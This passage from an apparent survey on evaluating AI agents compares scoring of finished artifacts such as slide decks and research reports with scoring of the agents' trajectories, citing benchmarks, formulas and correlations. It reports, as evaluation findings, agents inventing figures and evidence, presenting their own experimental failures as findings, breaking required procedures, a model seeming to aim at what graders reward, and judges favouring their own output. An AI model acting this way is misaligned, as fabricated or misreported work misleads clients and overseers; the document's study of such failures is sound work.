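- Detection time is the number of actions, or the time, between the introduction of a fault and its discovery. The evaluator also counts the parts of the artifact that the fault affected in the meantime.
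- Repair locality covers the share of units, such as slides, that the agent changes in a repair, and whether it changes the right ones.
- Preservation is the share of accepted work that is still good after the repair.
- Traceability is how complete the record is and how well it links each decision to evidence.
- Efficiency is the time, money, tool calls or human help needed per successful run.

Suppose an agent misreads the sales table and puts the wrong figures on slide 7 at action 20. It then repeats them in the summary on slide 2 and the outlook on slide 11. At action 50, it compares the chart with the scanned page and notices the mistake. The detection time is 30 actions, and the fault has spread to two more slides.

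The agent could now correct only the three slides that need it, which would change 25% of the deck. If it generates the whole deck again instead, it changes 100% of the slides. If text now runs off the edge of two of the nine slides that were fine before, the agent has preserved 7/9 of its good work, or 78%. A score for the finished deck would include those two bad slides but not show that the agent had already got them right.

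Such damage is common. Wang and colleagues cite Mr. Dre, a test of research agents in which revisions damaged 16% to 27% of what earlier drafts had got right in content or citation quality.

Detection time can't be measured for a fault that the agent never corrects, such as the invented figures in the original example. An average over detected faults would favor an agent that quickly finds typos and misses everything else, so evaluators must also report the share of faults that the agent never found. To measure detection time, they need to know when each fault began, which they can work out from earlier versions of the deck or control by planting the faults themselves.

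Cost per success is easier to calculate. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro cost an average of $4.20 per task and completed 30.3% of them, so each completed task cost about $13.90. Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.60 per task and completed 11.4%, or about $5.30 per completed task. The weaker model costs less per success, but it is better value only if somebody notices its failures and they do no harm. A board that acts on a chart of invented data may lose much more than the price of another run.

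Few tests use such measures. Wang and colleagues compare 18 test protocols, of which five explicitly evaluate the trajectory and another five do so in a limited or indirect way. *Paper2Poster*, the closest of the 18 to the board deck, does not evaluate it at all.

### One score for a whole research trajectory

Wang and colleagues list their measures separately, but *An Evaluation-Centric Paradigm for Scientific Visualization Agents* adds up points for picture quality, correct software settings, and the time and money spent. In its example, one agent scored 27 out of 40 and took about 302 seconds, while another scored 25 out of 45 and took about 159 seconds. A scientist who needs a quick result might prefer the second agent. The totals also don't show how much of the difference in score comes from picture quality.

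Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, multiply instead of adding. Their score for a deep research agent's trajectory, which they call its utility, is

U = A × E^a × Q^b,

where A is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, E is efficiency, Q is the quality of the reasoning, and a and b are weights. In a sum, great efficiency can make up for invented evidence. In a product, a very low value for either one pulls down the whole score.

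Efficiency depends on the number of steps T and the total cost of the agent's actions. Steps cost more if the agent gets stuck, which means that two in a row return similar material and bring it no closer to the answer. If every step costs 1 and the agent never gets stuck, the formula becomes

E = (1 + γ ln T) / (1 + ln T),

where γ sets a small bonus for solving longer tasks. With γ = 0.5, a run of 10 steps scores 0.65 and a run of 100 steps scores 0.59. Because of the logarithms, an agent can take ten times as many steps and lose very little.

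The quality of reasoning is a weighted average of two parts, grounding and robustness. For grounding, a model estimates the probability pᵢ that the cited evidence supports each of the N claims in the answer. The score is the geometric mean:

G = (p₁ × p₂ × ... × p_N)^(1/N).

Chen and colleagues choose this formula so that a single unsupported claim lowers the score sharply, but the effect shrinks as the answer gets longer. If one claim has a probability of 0.01 and the others have 0.99, the score is 0.63 for an answer with 10 claims and 0.95 for a report with 120. A single claim would give a long report a low score only if its probability were almost exactly zero.

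Robustness measures how quickly the agent recovers from misleading information that the designers planted in the test. The formula is

R = exp(−λD),

where D is the average number of steps before the agent makes progress again and λ sets how quickly the score falls. With λ = 0.1, an agent that recovers in 2 steps scores 0.82, and one that needs 10 scores 0.37.

Chen and colleagues use the term "high-score illusion" for the false impression that comes from counting only correct answers. An agent may search wastefully or invent evidence and still have a high success rate. The table shows four of the agents they tested.

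| Agent | Correct answers | Utility | Efficiency | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.2% | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 75.4% | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 65.8% | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| AgentFounder-30B | 60.1% | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

DeepSeek gave more correct answers than AgentFounder but had a much lower utility. Most of the difference comes from efficiency, about four fifths if efficiency and reasoning have equal weights. The illusion here is mainly that DeepSeek seemed more efficient than it was, which is a less serious problem than invented evidence.

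The published utility averages seem to cover only the correct answers, because a wrong answer scores 0 and an agent that is right 60.1% of the time could hardly average 0.81 over all its tasks. Multiplying the averages by the success rates gives about 0.66 for both OpenAI and Gemini, 0.49 for AgentFounder and 0.43 for DeepSeek. AgentFounder still scores higher than DeepSeek, but Gemini no longer scores higher than OpenAI.

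TRACE also measures how much help an agent needs. The evaluator shows the agent the beginning of an ideal trajectory and finds the smallest share of that trajectory that lets it succeed at a target rate, such as 90%. AgentFounder needed an average of 22% and DeepSeek 35%. Without help, both solved only 4% of the 50 very hard tasks used for this test, so comparing their success rates could not have revealed this difference.

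All of this requires a known correct answer. Even the efficiency score does, because the program measures progress by how closely each search result resembles that answer. A result that rules out a tempting wrong answer may therefore count as no progress. TRACE suits research questions with short, definite answers, but it can't score the board deck, or a market report with many defensible conclusions, unless somebody first decides what the right answer is.

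### Evidence from the history of a file

Some measures need only the successive versions of the agent's files. *IdeaTrail* (Guo, 2026) is a dataset of 1,170 artificial trajectories for training agents to develop research ideas. In the full version, the agent writes an audit of claims and their sources, then a synthesis, a list of candidate ideas and finally a proposal. One quality check, artifact incrementality, is whether the agent starts each file as a skeleton, then fills it in, revises and finalizes it, or unrealistically writes it all at once. Guo gives no formula for this check, but the dataset contains about as many file edits (5,803) as file-writing calls (5,846), a rough sign of gradual work.

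The check makes sense for training data that is supposed to resemble real research, but it doesn't measure quality, safety or efficiency. A script that builds all twelve slides of the board deck at once would fail even if every figure were right, while an agent that typed invented figures into a skeleton and then improved the colors three times would pass. Before using incrementality as a grade, an evaluator would need evidence that gradual drafting produces better decks.

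Guo also lists five faults, any of which is enough to reject a trajectory or send it for repair. Two are inventing evidence and straying from the intended problem, and the other three concern the order of events. For example, the agent must not open a web address that no earlier search returned, or search for a paper's full title before coming across it. The title rule is meant to catch artificial trajectories that reveal the planned ending too early, and it would be unfair to a real agent that remembered a well-known paper from its training. The web address rule is more useful for real agents, though it would need an exception for addresses the user supplied. Kaynar and colleagues apply the same principle in their program that checks an answer's numbers against tool outputs.

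## The case for scoring the work and the process together

A grader who sees only the board deck cannot tell how the agent got its sales figures, and the trajectory gives little evidence of whether the slides are readable. Supporters of a third position therefore conclude that evaluators need to score both. Wang and colleagues call the artifact, the trajectory and the system "related but not interchangeable" targets. In their view, a good score for a finished deck does not show that the agent planned well, used feedback or limited its repairs to the faulty parts.

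Careful work usually produces good results, but a single score can still miss problems. *MiroEval* (2026), a test of deep research agents, scores the research process and the finished report separately and reports a Pearson correlation of 0.88 between them. (Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line.) Squaring 0.88 gives 0.77, so process scores leave nearly a quarter of the variation in report scores unexplained. For example, Kimi-K2.5's process score of 64.2 did not predict its unusually low factuality score of 65.4. The correlation is also between average scores, so it is weak evidence that any one report is sound.

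Other tests show larger gaps. In *Willful Disobedience* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, broke at least one required procedure in 48 of 58 customer-service runs that had received a perfect score for the outcome. Some breaches were harmless, such as writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, but others, such as skipping a required tool, could have led to a wrong calculation. Visible effort can mislead too. In *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (2026), agents that did more research did not reliably write better reports unless they also received specific guidance.

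### Two scores, one score, or one score with access to the log

An evaluator can report the two scores side by side or blend them into one. A third option is to score only the artifact but let the judge search the trajectory when a claim needs checking.

*Report2Alpha-Bench* (2026), in which agents develop trading signals from financial research reports, presents a final score side by side with process measures for five abilities. The measures include how many of the report's core methods appear in the agent's plan, how many hypotheses the agent tries per round, and whether it drifts from its goal after the software condenses its earlier notes. According to the paper, the final score alone cannot show "where the difference lies". A developer can act on such a profile, but a buyer may find that one agent makes better decks and another works more carefully, and have no basis for choosing between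 them. Vendors can also advertise whichever score makes their agent look better.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues also report two separate scores in their tests of DeepSlide, but the second rates the talk rather than how the deck was made. On material from 20 research fields, DeepSlide roughly matched strong competitors on the artifact score and had a clearer lead on the delivery score. A single average would have blurred this difference.

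A blended score gives the buyer a ranking. If A is the score for the artifact, P is the score for the process and w is the weight of the artifact, the total is

T = wA + (1 − w)P.

Suppose one agent scores 95 for its deck and 70 for its process, and another scores 70 and 95. With equal weights, both get 82.5, although the first deck is much better and the two developers have different problems to fix. With a weight of w = 0.7 on the deck, the first agent gets 87.5 and the second 77.5. At that weight, an agent can make up for losing 3 points on the deck by gaining 7 on the process. Multiplying the scores, as in TRACE, still doesn't show which one is low.

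Some blends contain no process score at all. Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DuMateBench*, reconstruct 200 tasks from real sessions on DuMate, an agent product from the Chinese company Baidu. Their score is

F = 0.3P + 0.7J,

where P is now the share of fixed checks that the output passes and J is a model judge's score for its quality. About 93% of the fixed checks test whether a file exists, has a valid format or contains required content. Both parts therefore describe the delivered files. The blend hides differences even so. The harness Hermes with GPT-5.5 scored 0.804, and Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.805. Hermes passed 90% of the fixed checks and Claude Code 84%, but Claude Code's files were of higher quality (0.79 against 0.76). DuMate came first with all four models tested, a result that needs independent confirmation because Baidu employees helped write the benchmark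 and took its tasks from their own product.

Niu and colleagues used trajectories only to diagnose failures, reading 50 unsuccessful runs for each of two agents. In one run, the agent drew all 20 slides of a deck, then spent its remaining time checking for text overflow pixel by pixel and reached the 30-minute limit before exporting anything. The missing files were enough to show that the run had failed, but only the trajectory could show why. A process score that rewarded checking might have rated this run highly, even though the checking used up the time the agent needed to export the deck.

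### A judge that can open the log

The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a judge that uses both the record of a run and its result. NorthCUA is a family of agents that operate computers through the screen. After an agent stops, the judge, a second agent, receives the request, the criteria and a condensed record of the run. It can retrieve individual steps, screenshots and files, and inspect the workspace as the first agent left it.

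If the task was to export a workbook as a PDF, for example, the evaluator can see from the record that the agent gave the export command. It can then check the folder to see whether the PDF exists, and open the file to see whether its contents match the workbook. For each criterion, the evaluator must list its evidence, any remaining uncertainty and the operations it carried out itself.

NorthCUA's evaluator also rates process quality, efficiency and side effects separately from task completion, so its output resembles a set of side-by-side scores. However, if the user asks for a particular procedure, following it counts toward completion.

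A judge with a narrower job would open the log only to check the deck's claims, much as Kaynar and colleagues' program looks for an answer's figures in the tool outputs. This keeps the score focused on the client's deck and doesn't penalize the agent for working in an unusual way. However, the judge could miss misconduct that leaves the deck unchanged. If the agent had uploaded the confidential report to a public website that reads scanned tables, and had drawn a correct chart from the result, nothing on slide 7 would give the judge a reason to look for the upload.

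*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) shows why the evaluator's list of its own operations is a useful safeguard. HAL, a public leaderboard, keeps records of agents that handle airline customers. To grade a run, a program replays the correct actions through the software the agent used, which records them alongside the agent's own. The grader's actions therefore appear in 68% of 2,334 records. In 58 of these, the agent called no tools but the record shows the complete correct sequence, so a process score based on it would give the agent full marks.

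### What two versions of a file can show

Evaluators can learn something about the process without a log if they keep earlier versions of the file. *PPT-Eval* (Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 120 tasks that require editing existing PowerPoint decks, such as sorting a table or replacing a diagram. The grader compares the original deck with the modified one and ignores the actions in between. The benchmark gives partial credit for intermediate steps, but only if their results are still in the final file.

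Each task has a checklist arranged as a tree, with critical requirements and less important ones, which include leaving other slides alone. Where a branch has both kinds, its score is

s = max(0, C − 0.3(1 − N)),

where C is the average for the critical items and N is the average for the others. Suppose the company asks an agent to put the sales figures on slide 7 into a bar chart. The critical items are that slide 7 has a bar chart and that its figures match the report. An agent that invents the figures passes one of the two, so C is 0.5. If it also changes another slide without being asked and so fails one of four minor items, N is 0.75 and the score is 0.425. Mind2Web 2, the benchmark that inspired this design, would give 0 because a critical item failed completely.

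The penalty is capped, so an agent that draws the right chart but fails every minor item still scores 0.7, even if it has damaged all the other slides. Someone who had already approved those slides would probably prefer the original deck.

Claude Opus 4.5, working with a mouse and keyboard, completed 45% of the tasks, compared with 80% for people. The same model completed 62% when it edited the files through code in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Much of its difficulty therefore came from operating PowerPoint on the screen. Gandhi and colleagues also report the number of steps, the only measure of process in their results. The older Claude Sonnet 4 completed 42% of the tasks in an average of 12.3 steps, while Opus 4.5 took 21.0. A reader who saw only the success rates would miss this difference. Newer models may do better on both measures.

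Partial credit is also harder to calibrate than success. People prepared solutions to 30 tasks at four levels of completion, and Gandhi and colleagues checked whether the scores fell in the expected range. They did for all attempts with no progress and 89% of perfect ones, but for only 44% of attempts with some progress and 62% with significant progress. The rank correlation was still 0.84, because many of the scores outside the expected range fell in a neighboring one.

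Jang, Heisler and colleagues (2026), in *DECKBench*, test a series of edits. They collected 294 research papers with the slides that people had made for them. An agent makes a deck from a paper, and a simulated user compares it with the human deck and asks for a change. This happens five times, with users whose instructions range from detailed to brief. After each edit, a program calculates

improvement = D(old deck, human deck) − D(new deck, human deck),

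where D is the distance between two sequences of slides, even if they differ in length. If the distance falls from 0.30 to 0.27, the edit has improved the deck by 0.03.

The reported changes after five edits were small, from 0.002 to 0.023, and their meaning is unclear. By the formula, a positive number means the deck moved closer to the human one, but Jang and colleagues describe the same trend as "structural drift". When they looked at the slides, they found that repeated edits had reduced overflowing text and corrected many misplaced figures. Even if it were clear what a positive number meant, a single distance could not distinguish improvement from damage, because an edit that fixes slide 7 and spoils slide 3 may leave the distance unchanged.

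Mr. Dre, the test of report revision in the survey by Wang and colleagues, does separate them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, have a simulated user read a report and request a missing point, a change of format or simply another look. They then measure the incorporation rate, which is the share of requests that the agent carried out, and the break rate:

B = (covered points whose score fell) / (points covered before the revision).

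Suppose a market report covers 20 points and the user asks for one more. If the agent adds it but cuts or weakens six others, the incorporation rate is 100% and the break rate is 30%. In the real results, agents usually carried out more than 90% of requests, but when asked for content, they damaged an average of 31% of the points already covered. Four of the five agents therefore covered less after a user asked them to add something.

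The paper's headline range of 16% to 28% matches the five agents' averages across the three kinds of feedback. The highest average is 27.5%, which may be why the survey gives the range as 16% to 27%. Citations also got worse. When asked only to reflect and revise, Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research returned reports with no citations 68% of the time.

After requests for content, handing the revision to a separate agent reduced the break rate of OpenAI's system from 29.6% to 10.7%. But the share of cited claims that their sources supported fell by 30 percentage points from the first draft, compared with 22 points without the separate agent. A developer who looked only at the break rate would have called the change a success. The systems tested were not the strongest available, and Chen, Li and colleagues leave open how much stronger models would help.

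### Delivering the evidence with the work

A client who cannot get the vendor's log can ask for part of the process as a deliverable. Chen, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability*, propose a ledger with an entry for every claim in a text:

1. The entry pairs the claim with the passages that should support it.
2. A model decides whether the passages support the claim, contradict it, fail to establish it or give mixed evidence.
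3. The model adds its confidence and a short reason.
4. Any claim without clear support goes back to the author, who can revise it, look for better evidence or delete it.

For the board deck, one ledger entry might contain the claim that the northern region had the highest sales. The PDF reader returned only the title of the sales table, so the passages would not establish the claim, and the model should send the entry back. This check works only if a program copies the passages from the report or from tool outputs. If the agent can type the evidence itself, it can put the same invented figures in the ledger and on the slide.

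Chen, Yu and Wang tested the method on 2,335 claims from three collections of fact-checks, climate claims and scientific claims. The model chose the right relation for 67.6% of them, compared with 38.3% for a simple text classifier. It sent back 1,270 of the 1,435 claims with a problem (88.5%), but also 295 of the 900 sound ones (32.8%).

Those false alarms would matter more for the board deck, because 61% of the test claims had a problem, while most claims in a good deck do not. Suppose the deck makes 120 claims and only the five on slide 7 are wrong. At the same rates, the model would send back about four of the wrong claims and 38 of the 115 correct ones. Someone would have to review 42 claims to find the four, which is still much less work than checking all 120. The test also supplied the evidence for each claim, whereas an agent making a real deck must first find the right passages.

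A ledger shows whether a claim has support, but not how the agent behaved. It omits the failed attempt to read the table, the cost of the run or a confidential file sent to an outside service. It complements an artifact score well, but cannot replace a trajectory if the client cares about those things.

### How few tests cover both

The survey by Wang and colleagues compares six test protocols for text and two-dimensional visual work, the categories closest to reports, slides and posters. All six evaluate the finished work, but only Mr. Dre explicitly evaluates the process. MLR-Bench, which covers machine-learning research, and DV-World, which covers data visualization, evaluate the process in a limited or indirect way. DRACO, DiagramGenBenchmark and Paper2Poster do not evaluate it.

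The survey chose these protocols as representative examples, so one in six is not an estimate of how common joint evaluation is. That figure may overstate how closely evaluators look at the process, because Mr. Dre's main measures compare successive drafts and do not require the agent's searches. None of the six protocols grades both a finished deck and the complete record of how it was made.

### Choosing the cheapest check that works

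Grading every trajectory in full would take a lot of work, and many faults are visible without the trajectory. Wang and colleagues suggest a "requirement-to-check map", which links each requirement to the checks that test it and marks where several checks could be wrong in the same way. An evaluator can use such a map to find, for each requirement, the check that takes the least work and can still reveal a failure.

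*NFTBench* (2026) shows how much this condition matters. Its agents trade NFTs, which are digital tokens that record ownership. The paper compares graders that see only the final state, the states before and after, or the full trajectory, and tests them on deliberately altered runs:

- The final-state grader caught only 6 of 285 cases in which assets left an account without authorization.
- The before-and-after grader caught more violations overall, but it missed 239 of 254 cases in which the agent granted a permission and later withdrew it.
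- The full-trajectory grader caught all 1,357 violations.

Real misconduct may be harder to recognize than violations that researchers planted. Still, all three graders accepted all 366 legitimate alternative solutions. Graders can therefore check a trajectory for forbidden actions without requiring the agent to follow one route. That requirement is the main complaint of those who judge only the finished work.

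For the board deck, the map could look like this:

| Requirement | Cheapest check that can reveal a failure | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The deck has twelve slides | A program counts them | Finished file |
| The text is legible and fits on the slides | A program measures contrast and margins | Pictures of the slides |
| The sales figures match the report | A person compares the bars with the scanned table | Finished file and report |
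| A correction leaves the other slides alone | A program compares the two versions | Deck before and after |
| The agent keeps the report confidential | A program searches the log for uploads | Trajectory |
| The agent admits when it cannot read a table | The evaluator repeats the task with unreadable tables | Several finished decks |
| The board understands the company's position | Someone asks the members a few questions | The audience |

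Only one of the seven requirements has to be checked against the trajectory. A model judge would be cheaper than a person for comparing the sales figures, but only if it can read the scanned table. The right check also depends on who is asking, since a developer who wants to know why the figures are wrong has to search the tool outputs as well.

The map covers only the requirements that somebody thought of. Few people would have listed "do not rename a colleague", but an agent renamed one in the simulated company of Xu and colleagues. Evaluators can look for faults that nobody anticipated by reading a random sample of complete trajectories. If a fault occurs in 5% of runs, they need to read 59 trajectories for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

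## Does a high score for the finished work mean the work is good?

Judging only the finished work makes sense if work with a high score is good. Researchers usually test an automatic score by asking people to rank the same decks and calculating how closely the two rankings agree. Close agreement shows the score follows people's preferences, but people can like a deck without knowing whether it is accurate. Some researchers therefore plant faults in the work and check which evaluators detect them, or have experts grade the work by the standards of a real job.

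### How closely scores agree with people

Yang and colleagues collected people's rankings of slides that nine products made for seven purposes, such as business plans and product launches. *PresentBench* had people rank decks from five systems by overall quality for 24 of its 238 tasks. The table shows the average rank correlation between people's rankings and each kind of score. PPTEval is the model judge from PPTAgent.

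| Ranking method | Nine products | Five systems |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas for appearance | 0.71 | not tested |
| Checklists | not tested | 0.532 |
| Model judge gives ratings | 0.57 | not tested |
| PPTEval | 0.53 | 0.303 |
| Model judge compares decks two at a time | 0.52 | not tested |
| Model judge ranks all the decks at once | not tested | 0.258 |
| Other people | 0.85 | 0.664 |

In both studies, scores built from specific measurements or questions followed people's rankings more closely than the model judges' general ratings and rankings did. The studies used different decks and different people, so the two columns don't show that formulas work better than checklists. PPTEval appears in both, and its correlation is much lower in the second study, where people also agreed with one another less. As a share of the agreement among people, the formulas reach 84% and the checklists 80%.

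A correlation of about 0.5 allows serious mistakes. Suppose people rank five decks A, B, C, D, E from best to worst, and a checklist ranks them C, B, A, E, D. The correlation is 0.5, but the checklist puts the wrong deck first and four of the ten pairs in the wrong order. Over many tasks, people can use such a score to distinguish a strong product from a weak one, but it is a poor way to choose between two decks.

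The figure of 0.71 also comes only from the four formulas for appearance and leaves out the quiz on content and the editability levels. When Yang and colleagues tried the formulas one at a time, the contrast between text and background gave a correlation of 0.574, about the same as the model judge's ratings did. Rhythm, the variation in clutter from slide to slide, gave 0.618. Either formula, without using the meaning of the text, therefore predicted people's preferences at least as well as the model judge did. Yang and colleagues fairly describe the result as agreement with human aesthetic standards.

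### What people notice in three minutes

*PresentBench* also reports how agreement with people changes when the score leaves out one of its five groups of items.

| Items left out | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| None | 0.532 |
| Design | 0.453 |
| Completeness | 0.477 |
| Fundamentals | 0.490 |
| Correctness | 0.554 |
| Fidelity | 0.673 |

Agreement falls most without the design items and rises most without the fidelity items, which check whether the source material supports each slide. These figures are uncertain because there are only 24 tasks. If the correlation had a standard deviation of 0.35 across tasks, the standard error of the average would be about 0.07. But all the versions grade the same decks, so the differences between them are probably more reliable than that standard error implies.

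*PresentBench* explains this by saying that participants typically ranked all five decks in about three minutes and were unlikely to check facts against the source. That is about 36 seconds per deck, or two seconds per slide in an 18-slide deck. In that time, people can notice a cluttered layout or a missing conclusion, but they can't check a chart against a table on page 20 of the source.

The choice of systems adds to the effect. The five systems' order by average design score is NotebookLM, PPTAgent, Doubao, Gamma, Qwen. Their order by fidelity is Gamma, NotebookLM, Qwen, Doubao, PPTAgent. The correlation between the two orders is −0.2, so someone who ranked the decks by appearance would tend to disagree with the fidelity items even if the items were perfectly accurate.

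Without the fidelity items, the checklist's scores match people's rankings slightly better than those rankings match one another (0.673 against 0.664). This is possible because each person's ranking mixes widely shared preferences with personal ones. If the personal parts are independent and two people's rankings correlate at r, a score that captured only the shared part would correlate with each person's ranking at roughly √r, which is 0.81 for r = 0.664. Agreement among people therefore doesn't limit how well an automatic score can match their rankings, and a score that exceeds it may just be good at predicting first impressions.

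A developer who chose the scoring method with the highest agreement would drop the fidelity items. For the board deck, this would reward the wrong agent. With all five groups, the deck with the invented chart scored 96.7 and the honest deck, which admitted that the agent could not read the table, scored 96.8. Without fidelity, the averages are

invented: (1 + 1 + 1 + 11/12) / 4 = 0.979,

honest: (1 + 1 + 12/13 + 11/12) / 4 = 0.960.

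The deck with the invented chart now scores almost two points higher than the other. A hurried viewer would probably prefer it too, because its slide 7 shows a clear chart where the other deck has an apology.

Haste may not fully explain the lower agreement. The fidelity items could also lower it because the model judge makes mistakes when comparing slides with a long document. These items also favor decks that say very little, which people may reasonably dislike. A researcher could separate these explanations by giving a second group of people the source documents and an hour per deck. If their rankings agreed better with the full checklist than with the version without the fidelity items, haste would be the likely cause.

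Quick impressions are still useful evidence for some qualities. A board may see each slide for less than a minute, so text that looks too small at a glance is a real fault. Evaluators could test each group of items against people who can judge it, using ordinary viewers for design and readers with the report in hand for fidelity. Lau and colleagues did something similar when they compared their automatic judge with bankers.

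### False claims with matching citations

Readers of a long report may likewise assume that its claims are true because the prose is fluent and every sentence has a source. *DREAM* (Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "Mirage of Synthesis" and tests whether automatic evaluators make the same mistake. It compares its own evaluation method, also called DREAM, with two scores from DeepResearch Bench, an existing test of research agents. FACT checks whether each cited page supports the claim that cites it. RACE uses a model to write criteria for each question and mark the report against them.

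To test the evaluators on false claims, the researchers wrote 15 pairs of statements, each with a true claim backed by a sound source and a false claim backed by a source that supports it. One false claim cites a 2019 study to say that about 46% of bitcoin transactions involve illegal activity. The true version puts the share at less than 1%. Another false claim is the old rule that engine oil needs changing every 3,000 miles. The researchers then gave the evaluators batches of 15 claims, replacing a growing share of the true ones with false ones.

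FACT's score stayed at about 100% even when every claim in the batch was false. DREAM's factuality score fell almost in step with the share of false claims. It works in four steps:

1. A model picks the 30 claims in a report that matter most to the research question.
2. It writes neutral search queries for each claim. To check that inflation dropped to 2%, for example, it searches for the current inflation rate, because searching for the claim itself would tend to find pages that agree with it.
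3. It collects passages that support the claim and passages that contradict it.
4. It labels the claim supported, partly supported, contradicted or unverifiable.

With S, P and C as the numbers of supported, partly supported and contradicted claims, the score is

F = (S + 0.5P) / (S + P + C).

The researchers designed the test so that FACT would fail, by choosing sources that would satisfy a citation check. The more informative result is that an independent search exposed the false claims. But several of these were famous myths, such as a flat Earth and staged moon landings, which many web pages debunk. An error in an obscure market figure would be harder to find. A few claims, such as that electric cars "may" increase emissions, were also too cautious to be plainly false.

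Ben Avraham and colleagues gave the evaluators the claims directly instead of hiding them in complete reports, so the evaluators didn't have to choose which claims to check. If a report makes 120 claims, five of them false, an evaluator that checks 30 at random has a 23% chance of checking none of the false ones. DREAM picks the most important claims, which makes it more likely to catch a false conclusion and less likely to catch a small invented detail.

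The formula also ignores unverifiable claims. A report on a private company might make 25 claims that the web supports and five about internal sales that the agent invented. If a search finds nothing about those five, the score is 25/25, or 100%. The sales figures on slide 7 would be ignored in the same way, because the real ones appear only in the company's own report. DREAM argues that an evaluator needs abilities similar to the agent's, such as web search. To check the board deck, it would need the company's report and a tool that can read the report's scanned table.

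Results for real research agents also show that an agent can score higher on citations but lower on factual accuracy. LangChain's open-source agent, running on GPT-5, scored 15.9 out of 100 for citation integrity, which combines how often a report cites sources and how well those sources support its claims. Smolagents' agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, scored 4.8 because it rarely linked claims to specific sources. But it scored 58.2 for factuality, compared with 44.6 for LangChain's agent.

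### Outdated and illogical reports

A report can also contain claims that were once true but no longer are. To test this, Ben Avraham and colleagues chose 20 fast-changing topics and had an agent write three reports on each. One used information up to December 2025. For the other two, they blocked search results from after the start of January 2025 and January 2024, respectively. The table compares two RACE scores with DREAM's coverage score, which is the share of key facts the report contains.

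| Score | December 2025 | January 2025 | January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE, comprehensiveness | 50.0 | 50.0 | 44.8 |
| RACE, insight | 50.5 | 48.8 | 41.7 |
| DREAM, coverage | 79.4 | 44.8 | 22.3 |

RACE scores barely differed between a current report and one that was almost a year out of date. On the question of who leads the Catholic Church, the RACE comprehensiveness score was 48.3 for the current report and 53.8 for the January 2025 version, which predates the election of Pope Leo XIV. DREAM's coverage score fell from 64 for the current report to 0 for the outdated one.

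The difference comes from the wording of the criteria. For a report on the legal status of TikTok in the United States, RACE's criterion was that the report give the deadline for the app's owner to sell its American business, which an old report with an old deadline meets. DREAM's agent searched the web before writing its questions, so it checked whether the report gave the deadline as January 23, 2026.

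Specific questions also go out of date. An evaluator who reused the TikTok question a year later would penalize reports for leaving out a date that no longer mattered, so the evaluating agent must write new questions for each round of testing. Results can then differ between rounds even if the agents being tested haven't changed. DREAM's score also rose slightly for the older report on two of the 20 topics, the supply of weight-loss drugs and the prediction of protein structures.

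To test whether the scores reflected the quality of reasoning, the researchers had an agent write ten pairs of reports from the same sources. One report in each pair argued soundly, while the other contained faults such as circular arguments, selective evidence and unsupported claims about causes. DREAM had a second agent follow a written plan for checking each argument, using searches where necessary. Its reasoning score was about 40% lower for the faulty reports. RACE's score was only about 9% lower, and it rated several of the faulty reports above the sound ones. Ten pairs are a small sample, and planted faults may be more obvious than those agents produce unprompted.

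### Level on an index, 17 points apart at work

Epoch AI tests agents on its own work and grades the results by hand. In October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Hong and colleagues warn that the leading models' average score of 65% does not mean they are 65% of the way to doing the job, because they may have met the easier requirements. If a person had submitted any of this work, Epoch AI would have rejected it or sent it back for revision.

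One of the failures resembles slide 7. GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models, but it set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone who read only the conclusion would have had little reason to doubt it, but checking the settings would have revealed the mistake. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but still crammed too much information into its chart, while a human designer made a simple one.

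In November's results, Hong reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. Yet the two models roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give Fable 5.2's score on the index as 174, a record at the time. The two measures also diverged in October's results, where GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Fable 5.1 on the index but level with it on Epoch AI's own work.

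A 17-point gap can come from very few tasks. With 11 tasks, as in October, two complete failures would lower an average by 18 points. The tasks also reflect the needs of one research organization, so a company that mainly wants sales decks might see a different gap. Even so, a near tie on a general index is weak evidence that two models will do a particular job equally well.

GPT-6.2 Astra's result may be weaker because the model aims at the wrong target. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that it seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly, which might not match what the user wants. This is a commentator's impression rather than a measurement, but hand grading like Epoch AI's could reveal such a difference.

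Epoch AI's results are evidence against relying on an easy substitute for grading finished work by hand, such as an index or a quick vote. Its graders also judge what the models deliver, so the results don't discredit judging finished work in general. However, hand grading takes much more of people's time, which limits a test to a small number of tasks.

### Bias and visual errors in model judges

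Evaluators use model judges to save that time, but a model can be a poor judge of its own work. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues found that more advanced models were no less biased toward their own output, and in some cases more so. So developers can't assume that switching to a stronger judge will solve the problem. The same bias can affect an agent's choice between drafts. If it drafts two versions of slide 7 and corrects one with a person's help, it may still choose the one it wrote alone for the final deck.

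A judge from the same company as the agent might have a similar bias. *PresentBench* uses Google's Gemini 3 Flash as its judge, and Google's NotebookLM came first. This does not show bias, since NotebookLM may well have made the best decks. A simple check would be to repeat the evaluation with another company's judge. Zhao and colleagues did this in their own test, and the ranking changed little.

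Model judges can also misread a slide. A judge may have to detect that one label slightly overlaps another, or that a bar ends at 40 rather than 45. *PresentBench* acknowledges that these models' limited ability may make its scores less reliable.

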